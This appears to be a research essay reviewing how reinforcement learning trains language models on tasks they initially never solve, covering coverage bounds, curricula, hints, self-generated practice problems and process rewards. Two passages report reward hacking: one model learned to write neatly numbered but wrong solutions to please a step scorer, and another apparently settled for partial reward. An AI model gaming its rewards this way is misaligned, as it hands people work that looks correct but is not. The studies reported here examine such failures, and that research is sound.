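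The mathematical check has changed in one way, because Lean proofs can build on anything in Mathlib and get shorter as the library grows. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a correct argument and still fail because Mathlib lacks a standard result the argument needs. Mathlib's growth could therefore explain part of the progress over several years, but not the differences between models that used the same version of the library on the same problems.

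### Factoring records

The RSA numbers are public factoring challenges, each the product of two large primes. A computer checks an answer by multiplying the two primes. The record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020, when RSA-250 was factored (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Eric Lu broke it on 3 September 2026 by factoring RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits. Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, which has 896 bits, on 19 September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) describes how AI coding agents helped both of them by adapting existing open-source software to graphics processors and running it on idle machines.

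Since the 1990s, mathematicians have had a factoring method, the number field sieve, that replaces guessing with a long and predictable calculation. No AI learned to factor by trial and error here, and guessing a 130-digit prime would be as hopeless as guessing a password. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook puts the security of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, or about 2 × 10²² steps. By the usual formula for the sieve, RSA-260 needs about 2.6 times as much work as the 2020 record, and RSA-896 needs nearly seven times as much.

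A factor of seven is modest for six years of progress in hardware, so these numbers could probably have been factored some time earlier if somebody had been willing to adapt the software and pay for the machines. The agents made it easier to adapt the software. The order in which the RSA numbers fall depends mainly on their size and on who tries to factor them. This is better evidence for compute and attention as explanations than for a barrier to learning.

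### Reach, compute, attention and credit

Compute is only partly a separate explanation from reachability, because reachability depends on a stated budget and a bigger budget is one way to make a task reachable. But the evidence rules out compute as the whole explanation. Models with the same budget solve different shares of the same list, and MEME beat *Agent57* at *Asterix* with a small fraction of the practice.

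Karpathy's suggestion that progress follows the interest of the leading companies fits the RSA records well and probably explains a lot of the progress in mathematics as a whole. Companies trained their models heavily on mathematics, and few people had tried the integer-sequence conjectures before Google DeepMind and Epoch AI did. But the suggestion doesn't fit *Montezuma's Revenge* well, since researchers gave that game more attention than almost any other on the Atari list because their agents kept failing at it. Attention also can't easily explain why one model solved one Erdős problem in all six attempts and failed in every attempt at 56 others, though the attempts varied in budget and software setup.

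Credit assignment explains *Skiing* better than reachability does. It matters less for a single open problem, because the first accepted proof solves it and nothing more needs to be learned. A missing first success is the most convincing explanation for the early history of *Montezuma's Revenge*, because methods as different as a novelty bonus, a demonstration and a saved state all worked by getting the agent to its rewards.

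All of this evidence is biased towards success, because people announce the problems AI solves and usually don't report the rest. When OpenAI published ten proofs in August 2026, at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same money on and failed to solve. Researchers also choose problems they expect to solve. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) reports that the system AxiomProver autonomously proved a conjecture the researchers had picked because they thought it was within reach of Mathlib. On the fixed list of Erdős problems, 51 of the 68 were still open at the end of October, although each had a Lean statement against which any proof could be checked. A reader who sees only the successes will conclude that a good check is nearly enough.

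## What happens when a language model never succeeds at a task, and what helps?

A language model that never passes a check generally keeps failing if it trains only on that check. The most reliable fix so far is to add related tasks that the model can sometimes pass, such as smaller versions of the problem or the same problem with the start of a solution filled in. Rewards for partial progress can help a lot when the success rate is low, but they have mostly failed when it is zero.

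### Coverage and computing time

Theorists call the probability that a starting model gives to good answers its *coverage*. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that poor coverage sets a minimum on the computation a learner needs, even if the learner needs to check only a few answers.

Their learner can ask the model for a sample answer, and it can submit an answer to find out its reward. They count the two separately because sampling is often cheap, while a reward may require a slow proof checker or a human grader. They then compare the starting model, π₀, with the best policy, π\*:

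*C* = the largest value of π\*(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) over all prompts *x* and answers *y*

This is the *coverage coefficient*, and a large value means poor coverage. The "best" policy is the one with the highest average reward after subtracting a KL penalty of strength β, which keeps the policy near the starting model.

For one task with a pass/fail check, the coefficient is easy to work out. The best policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor:

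*C* = *e*^(1/β) / (1 − *p* + *p* *e*^(1/β))

If the penalty is weak, this is close to 1/*p*, the average number of attempts to a first success. If the penalty is strong, *C* can't exceed *e*^(1/β), but then even the best policy stays so close to the starting model that it may rarely pass.

Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework needs at least on the order of *C* or *e*^(*R*/β) samples, whichever is smaller, where *R* is the largest possible reward. This lower bound does not apply to the number of checks. An earlier method, XPO, needs on the order of *d*²/ε² checks regardless of coverage, where *d* is the number of features that describe an answer and ε is how far below the best policy the learner may finish. With ten features and an ε of 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 checks, even for a model that passes once in a billion attempts.

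The two results are compatible because a learner can get information about many answers by checking one. If answers share features, it can find out what a good answer looks like from a few well-chosen checks. It still has to produce a good answer, and it can only get answers by sampling from models. Reducing the time or resources each check takes doesn't reduce the sampling needed, so the theorem is close to a formal version of the objection to the verifiability thesis.

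It holds for a simplified kind of model, though, called *linear softmax*:

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(⟨θ, φ(*x*, *y*)⟩ / β)

Here φ is a fixed list of *d* features, and training adjusts only their weights, θ. This is roughly like training only the last layer of a language model, whereas developers usually train many layers. The bound is also for the worst case, like the bounds for combination locks. Fewer checks are needed only if the features are informative. With a random password, checking one guess gives no information about the others, so *d* would be about as large as the number of possible passwords.

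Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few checks and a number of samples polynomial in *C*. It relies on extra sampling from the starting model while it explores. They prove that changing only the training objective, for instance by adding an exploration bonus, can't match this in polynomial time. Under stronger assumptions, a learner that explores one step at a time needs good coverage only at each step. This can take vastly fewer samples on long answers, because small gaps in coverage at each step multiply over the whole answer.

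### Coverage for repeated sampling

The coverage coefficient depends on the single worst answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that is less sensitive to extremes, the *coverage profile*. They draw answers from a good policy π and ask how often the model π̂ gives them far less probability than π does:

Cov(*N*) = the probability that π(*y* | *x*) / π̂(*y* | *x*) is at least *N*

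They prove that a small Cov(*N*) is necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling to work well, where a developer draws *N* answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If Cov(1,000) is 5%, best-of-*N* sampling with about a thousand answers falls short of the good policy by roughly 5 percentage points, up to a constant factor.

Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't extend to reinforcement learning. They write that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for methods such as GRPO, but that this is less well understood. So theorists still don't know how much coverage a model needs for such training to work.

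They do offer an explanation of where coverage comes from. A model that learns to predict text gains coverage of a task if good answers to it appear reasonably often in the training text. The usual measures of pretraining can fail to reflect this, because they average over all answers, while coverage depends on the rare answers to which the model gives too little probability. In one experiment on a graph problem, the average measure kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

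### A film quote and an algebra problem

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report the most direct experiment on starting success rates. They trained models to produce one exact string, the film line that compares life to a box of chocolates. The sparse reward required the whole line. The dense reward used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the line. The models are from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

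| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model did worst. It never produced the line in 10,000 samples, so its true success rate was probably below 0.03%.

Comparing four different models can't show that the starting rate caused the difference, so Clay and colleagues also changed the rate within each model. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate examples, on a mix of one-fifth the target line and four-fifths other film quotes. This raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 0% to 42.8%, and training with the sparse reward then raised it to 100%. After the same fine-tuning, the other three models started between 8% and 29% and finished above 92%. When the researchers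 instead trained the models away from the line, all four started at zero and stayed there. The check was the same in every case, and changing only the starting rate determined whether training worked.

Clay and colleagues describe the sparse-reward run on Qwen3-1.7B as a complete failure. That seems too strong, since the model's success rate rose about twentyfold. The smaller model might also have improved more with a longer run, since Qwen2-7B didn't improve for roughly the first 40 steps.

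They repeated the experiment with a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

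Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.92%. The sparse reward raised this to 10.2%, and a dense reward raised it to 92.2%. The film quote started at a similar rate, 3.5%, and reached 99.9% with a sparse reward, so the starting rate alone doesn't determine the final rate.

The difference has several possible explanations. The 3.92% is five successes in 128 attempts, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%. The two tasks also used different models. Finally, every success on the quote reinforces the same words, whereas correct answers to the algebra problem can come from different derivations or from a lucky mistake. An update that favours one of these routes may do little to make the others more likely.

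The dense reward also gave far more information than most developers could supply, because designing such a reward requires already knowing the solution. A 32-billion-parameter model judged each attempt against five milestones written for this one problem, such as setting up the factorisation and subtracting the pair that was counted twice. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and the correct answer earned 1.

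Even this reward failed when Clay and colleagues had first trained the model away from the correct answer, 117. The model's average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never answered 117. Answering 118 earns exactly 0.6, as does reaching all five milestones with a wrong final answer. The model may therefore have learned to earn this partial reward without reaching the correct answer, much like Kakade's learner, which settled on the smaller of two rewards.

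Clay and colleagues conclude that a good dense reward can teach a model a behaviour it almost never produces at first. Their results support this for starting success rates between 0.3% and 4%. In the runs that started at zero, the dense reward produced no successes either. Edit distance may be a poor guide when the model starts that far from success, because an unrelated sentence of the right length can score as well as a clumsy paraphrase.

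### Graphs with ten branches

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that their small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved at first. The model reads a list of connections that describes a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and has to write out the path from the centre to a named endpoint. A model that could copy out one branch without error would succeed a tenth of the time by picking a branch at random. Their model evidently couldn't copy even one branch reliably.

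They tried four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only the pass/fail result.
- VinePPO, which restarts from several points within an attempt and credits the steps after which more of the new completions succeed.
- Progress rewards, which do much the same but have a helper model write the completions.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which aims for at least one success in a set of attempts and so should encourage variety.

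All four methods learned an easier version with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. They stayed at zero on the ten-branch graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh trained the two step-by-step methods for about five times as long as the others, because their iterations were slower, and saw no improvement.

Those two methods are supposed to provide a dense reward, but they calculate it from later successes. A step earns credit if it raises the chance that a completion passes. If every completion fails, that chance is zero before and after the step, so the step earns no credit.

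Prakash and Buvanesh then used helpers that could do the task. One solved about 65% of the ten-branch graphs and produced a non-zero signal about 50% of the time. The other solved about 85% and produced a non-zero signal about 60% of the time. The model still never solved a graph, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the model being trained. If so, a step that puts a helper in a good position might not do the same for the model.

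The remedy that worked was to make half of the training set easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes. The model then learned to solve the ten-branch graphs too, using ordinary Dr. GRPO. The starting model, the algorithm and the check for the hard task were unchanged, so this is probably the cleanest demonstration that a first success can depend on something other than the check.

Other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of five nodes each, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer. With five branches of two nodes each, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the average reward levelled off around 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

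It would have been hard to predict which of these graphs would work, but a developer may not need to, because Prakash and Buvanesh found that a mixture of all four sizes also worked. Their explanation is that easier graphs teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and going back, and that searching over these skills is much shorter than searching over individual words. The same effect occurs in a curriculum of combination locks that share their good actions. But the experiment covers only one small model and one artificial task, for which easier versions are trivial to make.

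### Hints from a known solution

If someone has already solved the problem, a developer can give the model the beginning of the solution. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this in *POPE* for mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts.

For each problem, they cut a human-written solution at several evenly spaced points and used as a hint the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. The hint was part of the prompt, and the model was never trained to reproduce it. This method changes the set of tasks but does not change the reward. Salimans and Chen used a recorded game of *Montezuma's Revenge* in a similar way.

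The results below are for the hard training problems themselves, without hints.

| Training | Success per attempt | Success within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems, with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard problems and 256 easy ones | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| The same, plus hints | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Hard problems and about 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
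| The same, plus hints | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Imitation of full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Hints helped in every comparison, but ordinary training on the hard problems alone also raised the success rate, from 0.6% to 13.6%. The model must therefore have had some chance of solving at least some of these problems from the start. Failing a problem 128 times in a row only shows that the success rate is probably below about 2.3%, and a model with a 1% success rate would do so more than a quarter of the time. At an average rate of 0.6%, eight attempts at each of the 256 hard problems would produce about a dozen successes, which is enough to start learning.

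Qu and colleagues found that adding easy problems slowed progress on hard ones, which appears to contradict Prakash and Buvanesh. They attribute the slowdown to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving the model where it already earns rewards at the expense of everything else. They illustrated this with just two problems, one easy and one hard. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning of the hard one at first, while an equally easy but unrelated one slowed it a lot.

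The two studies may agree more than they seem to. The five-branch graphs required the same skills as the ten-branch graphs, whereas the easy mathematics problems were a general mixture. The two-branch graphs didn't teach the right skills and, like the easy mathematics problems, didn't help. Adding easier tasks could also do less harm on the ten-branch graphs, because training on those graphs alone achieved nothing. Training on the hard mathematics problems alone achieved a good deal, and adding easy problems could disrupt that progress.

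Practising on problems with hints seems to help a model solve problems without them because it goes back over the hint as it reasons. It restates earlier steps, checks them and sometimes starts again, so it also practises from points it could reach by itself. Qu and colleagues tested this by telling the model to continue without repeating any part of the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them.

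The experiments also included remedies that use no outside information. An entropy bonus made the model's output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Rewarding groups of attempts for containing at least one success didn't help either, and results got worse as the groups got larger.

Imitating the solutions did worse than ordinary training and lowered the model's score on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. Imitation changes the prior directly, and Wei recommends it for getting the success rate above zero. It worked well for the film quote. Qu and colleagues believe the score fell here because people write solutions in a style very different from the model's own reasoning, so copying them disrupts the model's existing abilities. Imitating solutions closer to the model's own style might still work, but those are hard to get for problems that no similar model can solve.

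### Practice problems that the model writes

Hints require a solution, and someone has to generate the smaller graphs. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues tested whether a model could write useful practice problems for itself in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026). Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One copy is the teacher and the other is the student.

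1. The teacher writes a set of 64 mathematics questions with answers.
2. The student trains on them for ten steps.
3. The student attempts 64 hard problems, and the teacher's reward is the improvement in the student's accuracy.
4. When the teacher's average reward exceeds one percentage point, the improved student becomes the new starting point.

The hard problems are those the model failed in all 128 attempts. The teacher is never shown these problems, and its only feedback is whether its questions helped. This remedy also changes the task set but leaves the final check the same.

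Practice on these questions made the model about four times as likely to solve a held-out MATH problem in a single attempt and about twice as likely to solve one within 32 attempts. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, the two rates rose about twofold and 1.5-fold. The questions also helped on a third collection that wasn't used to train the teacher. The starting rates were very low, so most of the problems remained unsolved.

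Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a model can write useful steps towards a problem it can't solve. For example, a model that can't do a difficult calculus question may still be able to write simple exercises on the chain rule. The exercises don't need correct answers, because the teacher's questions helped even though most of its answers were wrong. It mattered more that the questions were well formed and suitably difficult. The student therefore got better at real problems, which were checked reliably, by training on practice problems whose check was very unreliable. This counts somewhat against a theory that learning depends mostly on the quality of the check.

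SOAR doesn't entirely avoid the zero-reward barrier. If no set of practice questions ever produces even one additional correct answer out of 64, an improvement of 1.6 percentage points, the teacher gets no useful reward either. SOAR presumably works because changing the student a little, in many different ways, occasionally produces a success that repeated attempts by the unchanged student would not. It requires far more computation than ordinary training, since several students must be trained for each reward the teacher receives.

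*Asking the Right Questions* (2026) uses a similar idea without this training loop. A model first writes an easier question related to its problem, such as a special case, and then attempts the original problem. This changes the model's context during the attempt while leaving its parameters unchanged.

### Scores for steps when every attempt fails

Another approach is to keep the same tasks and change the reward. A *process reward model* is a separate model trained to score each step of a solution. Its scores give failed attempts different rewards, so GRPO can compare them. But the scores can be wrong, and a model that trains on them may learn to get high scores without solving the task.

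*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits this risk by using the scores only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. If some pass and some fail, training uses the ordinary check. When the scores apply, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so a step gets more credit if good steps follow it. The method then compares these sums across the eight attempts, much as GRPO compares rewards.

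Problems on which every attempt fails are common. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 41.7% of problems in the MATH training set and 79.2% in a harder set called DAPO-MATH. One full pass of ordinary GRPO through the data reduced these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages of relative gains on six tests, so a small change in a low score can have a large effect on them. For example, the larger model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.67% to 10%, a relative gain of about 50% from solving one more problem out of 30. Averaging the scores themselves gives an improvement over GRPO of about 3 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

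The restriction seems to matter. When the step scores were the only reward, the smaller model's score on a 500-problem MATH test fell to 14.2%, compared with 39.8% under GRPO. It had learned to write longer, neatly numbered solutions that scored well but were often wrong.

The evidence that VeriGate gets models past the zero-reward barrier is weaker. Agrawal and colleagues report that the share of problems with no success fell faster with VeriGate than with GRPO. But when they trained the smaller model only on problems it still failed after a full pass of GRPO, its success rate on those problems stayed close to zero, at 1.6%. This training did improve its scores on other tests, so the model learned something useful about mathematics from the step scores, but not enough to solve the problems it trained on.

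Process scores are probably least helpful on problems the model never solves, where they are most needed. The scorer's ratings matched correctness fairly well on MATH but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions received low scores. A scorer is itself a trained model, and it may not rate good steps accurately on problems far beyond its ability.

### AlphaProof's variants

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, creates a curriculum for a single problem. It first trains on general problems, about 80 million according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). If it still can't solve a target problem, it generates variants of that problem and starts a new round of reinforcement learning on only the target and its variants. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, reports millions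 of variants.

Adding variants of the target problem changes the task set, and practicing on them changes what AlphaProof has learned before its next attempt at the target. Lean provides an exact check for any variant that someone can state in it. This gives AlphaProof an advantage over SOAR, whose teacher has to supply its own answers. A good verifier therefore makes practice problems easy to produce, a benefit that Wei's law doesn't mention.

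Having millions of variants may also get around the difficulty Prakash and Buvanesh found in choosing graphs. Many will be too easy, too hard or irrelevant, but some are likely to teach the right skill.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest one. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, it solved four, which Google DeepMind (2024) equated to a silver medal. The result shows that the whole system works, but not how much the variants, the general training and the computing each contributed. The researchers also acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025). Useful variants are harder to generate when nobody knows which simpler problems lead towards the target.

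### Does training go beyond the starting model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Clay and colleagues' summary of the evidence, trained models do better than the starting models with only a few attempts per problem, but the starting models catch up as the number of attempts grows.

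A starting model can catch up with its trained version on pass@1,024 partly because it gets so many attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.5% has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. If training raises that rate to 90%, the model becomes far more useful, but its pass@1,024 only rises from 99.4% to nearly 100%. Comparing the two versions this way is therefore a good test of whether the starting model could ever solve a problem, but a poor measure of how much training has improved it.

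Clay and colleagues reply that the limit comes from sparse rewards and that a dense reward can take a model beyond it. Their algebra problem doesn't quite show this, because the starting model had already solved it in 5 of 128 attempts. A defender of Yue's view could accept the rise to 92.2% as a large gain in reliability.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) provide a better counterexample in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model to apply individual text-changing functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combine them. The model learned to handle new combinations, including some with more functions than any training problem had. The graph experiment supports the same conclusion. Training on ten-branch graphs alone never produced a success, but adding five-branch graphs produced a model that solved about 85% of the ten-branch ones.

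These results suggest that what a model can learn through reinforcement learning depends heavily on the tasks in the training set. Training on a single hard problem can only reinforce successes that the model already produces. With a suitable set of related tasks, each success can change the model enough to make success on a harder task likely. The model still needs the component skills, or tasks on which it can acquire them. Qu and colleagues expect that a model will lack the necessary knowledge for some even harder problems, so hints may not be enough.

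## Can the chance of a first success be measured before training?

Adding reachability to the verifiability thesis helps forecasters only if they can estimate it without running the training. Sampling the model beforehand can show with little compute that a success is within reach, but showing that one is out of reach takes a great many samples. Most of the more exact measures require a known solution.

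### Conceptual jump size

The oldest candidate comes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of induction. Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, starts with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but its own price and its own chance of winning. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before winning should start with the bet that offers the highest chance per dollar. Searching for a solution works the same way if the price is time. The searcher should begin with the candidates that have the lowest ratio of time to probability. For the correct solution, this ratio is

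jump size = *t* / *p*

where *t* is the time needed to produce and test the solution, and *p* is the prior probability that the searcher gives it. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, quotes his explanation that he chose the name by analogy with human problem solving.

The ratio combines the verifiability thesis with its missing condition. A faster check reduces *t*, and a better prior raises *p*. For most hard tasks *p* matters far more, because it can vary by dozens of orders of magnitude.

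A searcher usually doesn't know in advance how long each candidate will take. In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin published a method that works without this knowledge. The searcher sets a time limit and divides it among the candidates in proportion to their prior probabilities. If none works, it doubles the limit and tries again. Solomonoff puts the total search time at less than 2*t*/*p*. By a simple count, this bound holds if each round continues where the last one stopped, but a search that starts over each round could need up to 4*t*/*p*.

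In one of Solomonoff's examples, a machine is given lines such as "35, 41, + : 76" and has to find a short program that computes the last number. It has seven building blocks, three for the inputs and four for the arithmetic operations. If all seven are equally likely, the program "first input, second input, add" has a probability of 1/7³, or 1/343. If each test takes a millisecond, the jump size is about a third of a second. After many such examples, nearly all the programs that worked have begun with the first and second inputs, so the probability rises to about 1/7 and the jump size falls to 7 milliseconds. Earlier successes have made the jump 49 times smaller, while the check has stayed the same. Solomonoff proposed "training sequences" of problems that keep every jump small, which is the idea behind a curriculum.

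Levin's search also works without a prior designed for the task. The candidates can be all possible computer programs, with each extra bit of length halving a program's probability. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) restates the result that one such searcher can solve any checkable task in about 2^*L* times as long as the best method takes, where *L* is the length in bits of that method's program. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10³⁰. In principle, the searcher can therefore solve every checkable task that has a solution, so the practical question is how long it takes.

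Jump size is hard to use as a forecast because *p* is the probability of the correct solution, and no correct solution is known for an unsolved problem. Solomonoff recommended jump size for finding out why a system had failed to reach a *known* solution. A developer can do something similar with a language model, without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token of a known answer. The product is only a minimum for the success rate, because the model might also pass with a different answer.

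### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure difficulty by how much careful search a task needs before random play can do the rest. They use a very simple learner:

1. List every possible sequence of the next *k* actions.
2. Try each sequence *m* times, finishing each attempt with random actions.
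3. Choose the first action of the sequence with the best average reward, then repeat from the next step.

With *A* actions per step and *T* steps, this takes *T*² × *A*^*k* × *m* steps of experience, or *T*² × *A*^(*k* + log_*A* *m*). The *effective horizon*, *H*, is the smallest value of *k* + log_*A* *m* that gives the learner at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The experience needed grows as *A*^*H*, compared with *A*^*T* in the worst case.

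For a combination lock, *H* is about as large as *T*, because random play almost never finishes the sequence. If every right action earns a point, *H* barely grows with *T*. It stays just as low if the game awards all the points at the end. So a delayed reward need not be an obstacle if better actions lead to a higher average score under random play. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, *H* is at most 10.2. The formula then gives about 180 million steps, compared with roughly 10²⁵ in the worst case. Two standard agents each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

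To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state of 155 games and gridworlds, many of them shortened to keep the list manageable. They trained DQN and another common agent, PPO, for 5 million steps on each. The predicted training times had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's actual times and 0.74 with DQN's, where 1 means a perfect ordering. One agent's times predicted the other's about as well. The typical prediction was still off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

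A cut-off on the predicted time also separated successes from failures with 86% accuracy for both agents. Predicting success on every task would have been 61% accurate for PPO and 75% accurate for DQN, because those are the shares of tasks they solved. The cut-off is therefore a clear improvement for PPO but less impressive for DQN, where two older measures reached 85%. The researchers also picked the best cut-off using these same results, which inflates the accuracy of every measure.

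In 104 of the 155 tasks, the action that leads to the best results under random play is also the best action overall. PPO solved 80 of these tasks, but only 15 of the other 51.

In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues made the same tasks less predictable by repeating the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. They also built a learner that explores only at random and uses a neural network to generalise from what it sees. It solved 69 tasks, while the standard agents PPO and DQN solved 96 and 76. It solved 85% of the tasks that both standard agents solved, and none of those that both failed. This suggests that the standard agents succeed mostly when random play already turns up useful rewards.

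*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats a language model writing an answer as moving through a tree, one token at a time, with a pass/fail check at the end of every branch. It proves that always taking the branch with the highest success rate when the remaining tokens are chosen at random is optimal, because that rate is above zero exactly when the branch contains a passing answer. The rule is easy to follow once the rates are known, but if random choices pass only once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, every rate that anyone can measure is zero.

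Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of the task's states and rewards, and anyone with that table can calculate the best policy directly. Building such a table is infeasible for full-length Atari games, let alone for writing proofs. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) describes the measure as hard to compute exactly even for small tasks, and estimates it by simulation for random tasks with at most 122 states. The effective horizon also leaves out generalisation, so it can't show how practice in one situation helps in another.

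Substitutes that need less computation can be badly wrong. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested two measures that need only the scores of untrained neural networks with random weights, using the task of moving a robot arm to a target. One measure rated an arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one. The other rated a reward only for reaching the target as easier to learn from than a reward for getting closer. Both results contradict what engineers know about such arms and what researchers find when they train agents.

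### Sampling the model beforehand

Pass@*k* avoids the need for a table or a known solution. A developer samples *n* answers to a problem, counts the *c* that pass, and estimates

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If one answer in 256 passes, the estimate of pass@64 is 25%.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model's test score before reinforcement learning predicts its results afterward. Developers often first train a model to imitate worked solutions, then apply reinforcement learning to the version with the best test score. Kang and colleagues made many versions of two models, trained them all with GRPO on mathematics, and compared the rankings before and after. The version that scored best before reinforcement learning was often not the best afterward.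 For example, imitating the same solutions repeatedly can raise the score while leaving less room for later improvement.

| Model | What differed between versions | Rank correlation with pass@1 | Rank correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Amount of imitation | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Amount of imitation | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B | Choice of solutions | 0.69 | 0.94 |
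| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Choice of solutions | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 was clearly better at ranking the versions than at predicting their actual scores. When the amount of imitation varied, a line fitted to half of the Mistral versions explained on average only 57% of the variation among the rest, and this figure changed a lot depending on which half was used. The comparison excludes a third model, Qwen3-4B, because its versions all ended up with similar scores. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) similarly reports that, across stages of pretraining, higher pass@*k* before reinforcement learning generally leads to higher pass@*k* after it.

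These models could already solve some of the problems, so the results mainly show that pass@*k* can predict how much a model will improve. They provide much less evidence about whether a model that never succeeds will start to.

### Two operations on five digits

In *Primitives and Paths*, Anqi Qu (2026) tested that case with a task simple enough to control. One operation, F, moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other, G, adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G. The check covers every intermediate string as well as the final one, so a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass.

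Before reinforcement learning, Qu trained versions of three small models by imitation, giving them different amounts of training. Qu trained some versions only on F and others on F and G separately. Some were then also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. Qu took 64 samples from each version on each of 150 held-out problems, then trained every version the same way with GRPO, in three separate runs. In the table, the first number is pass@64 before GRPO, and the second is the average success rate per attempt afterwards.

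| Earlier practice | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3% → 17.2% | 2.0% → 23.4% | 9.3% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0% → 45.2% | 63.3% → 97.9% | 7.3% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3% → 98.8% | 98.7% → 98.9% | 53.3% → 86.8% |

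The models that had practised F and G separately could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but none combined the two correctly in the test. The two Qwen models still couldn't do so after training.

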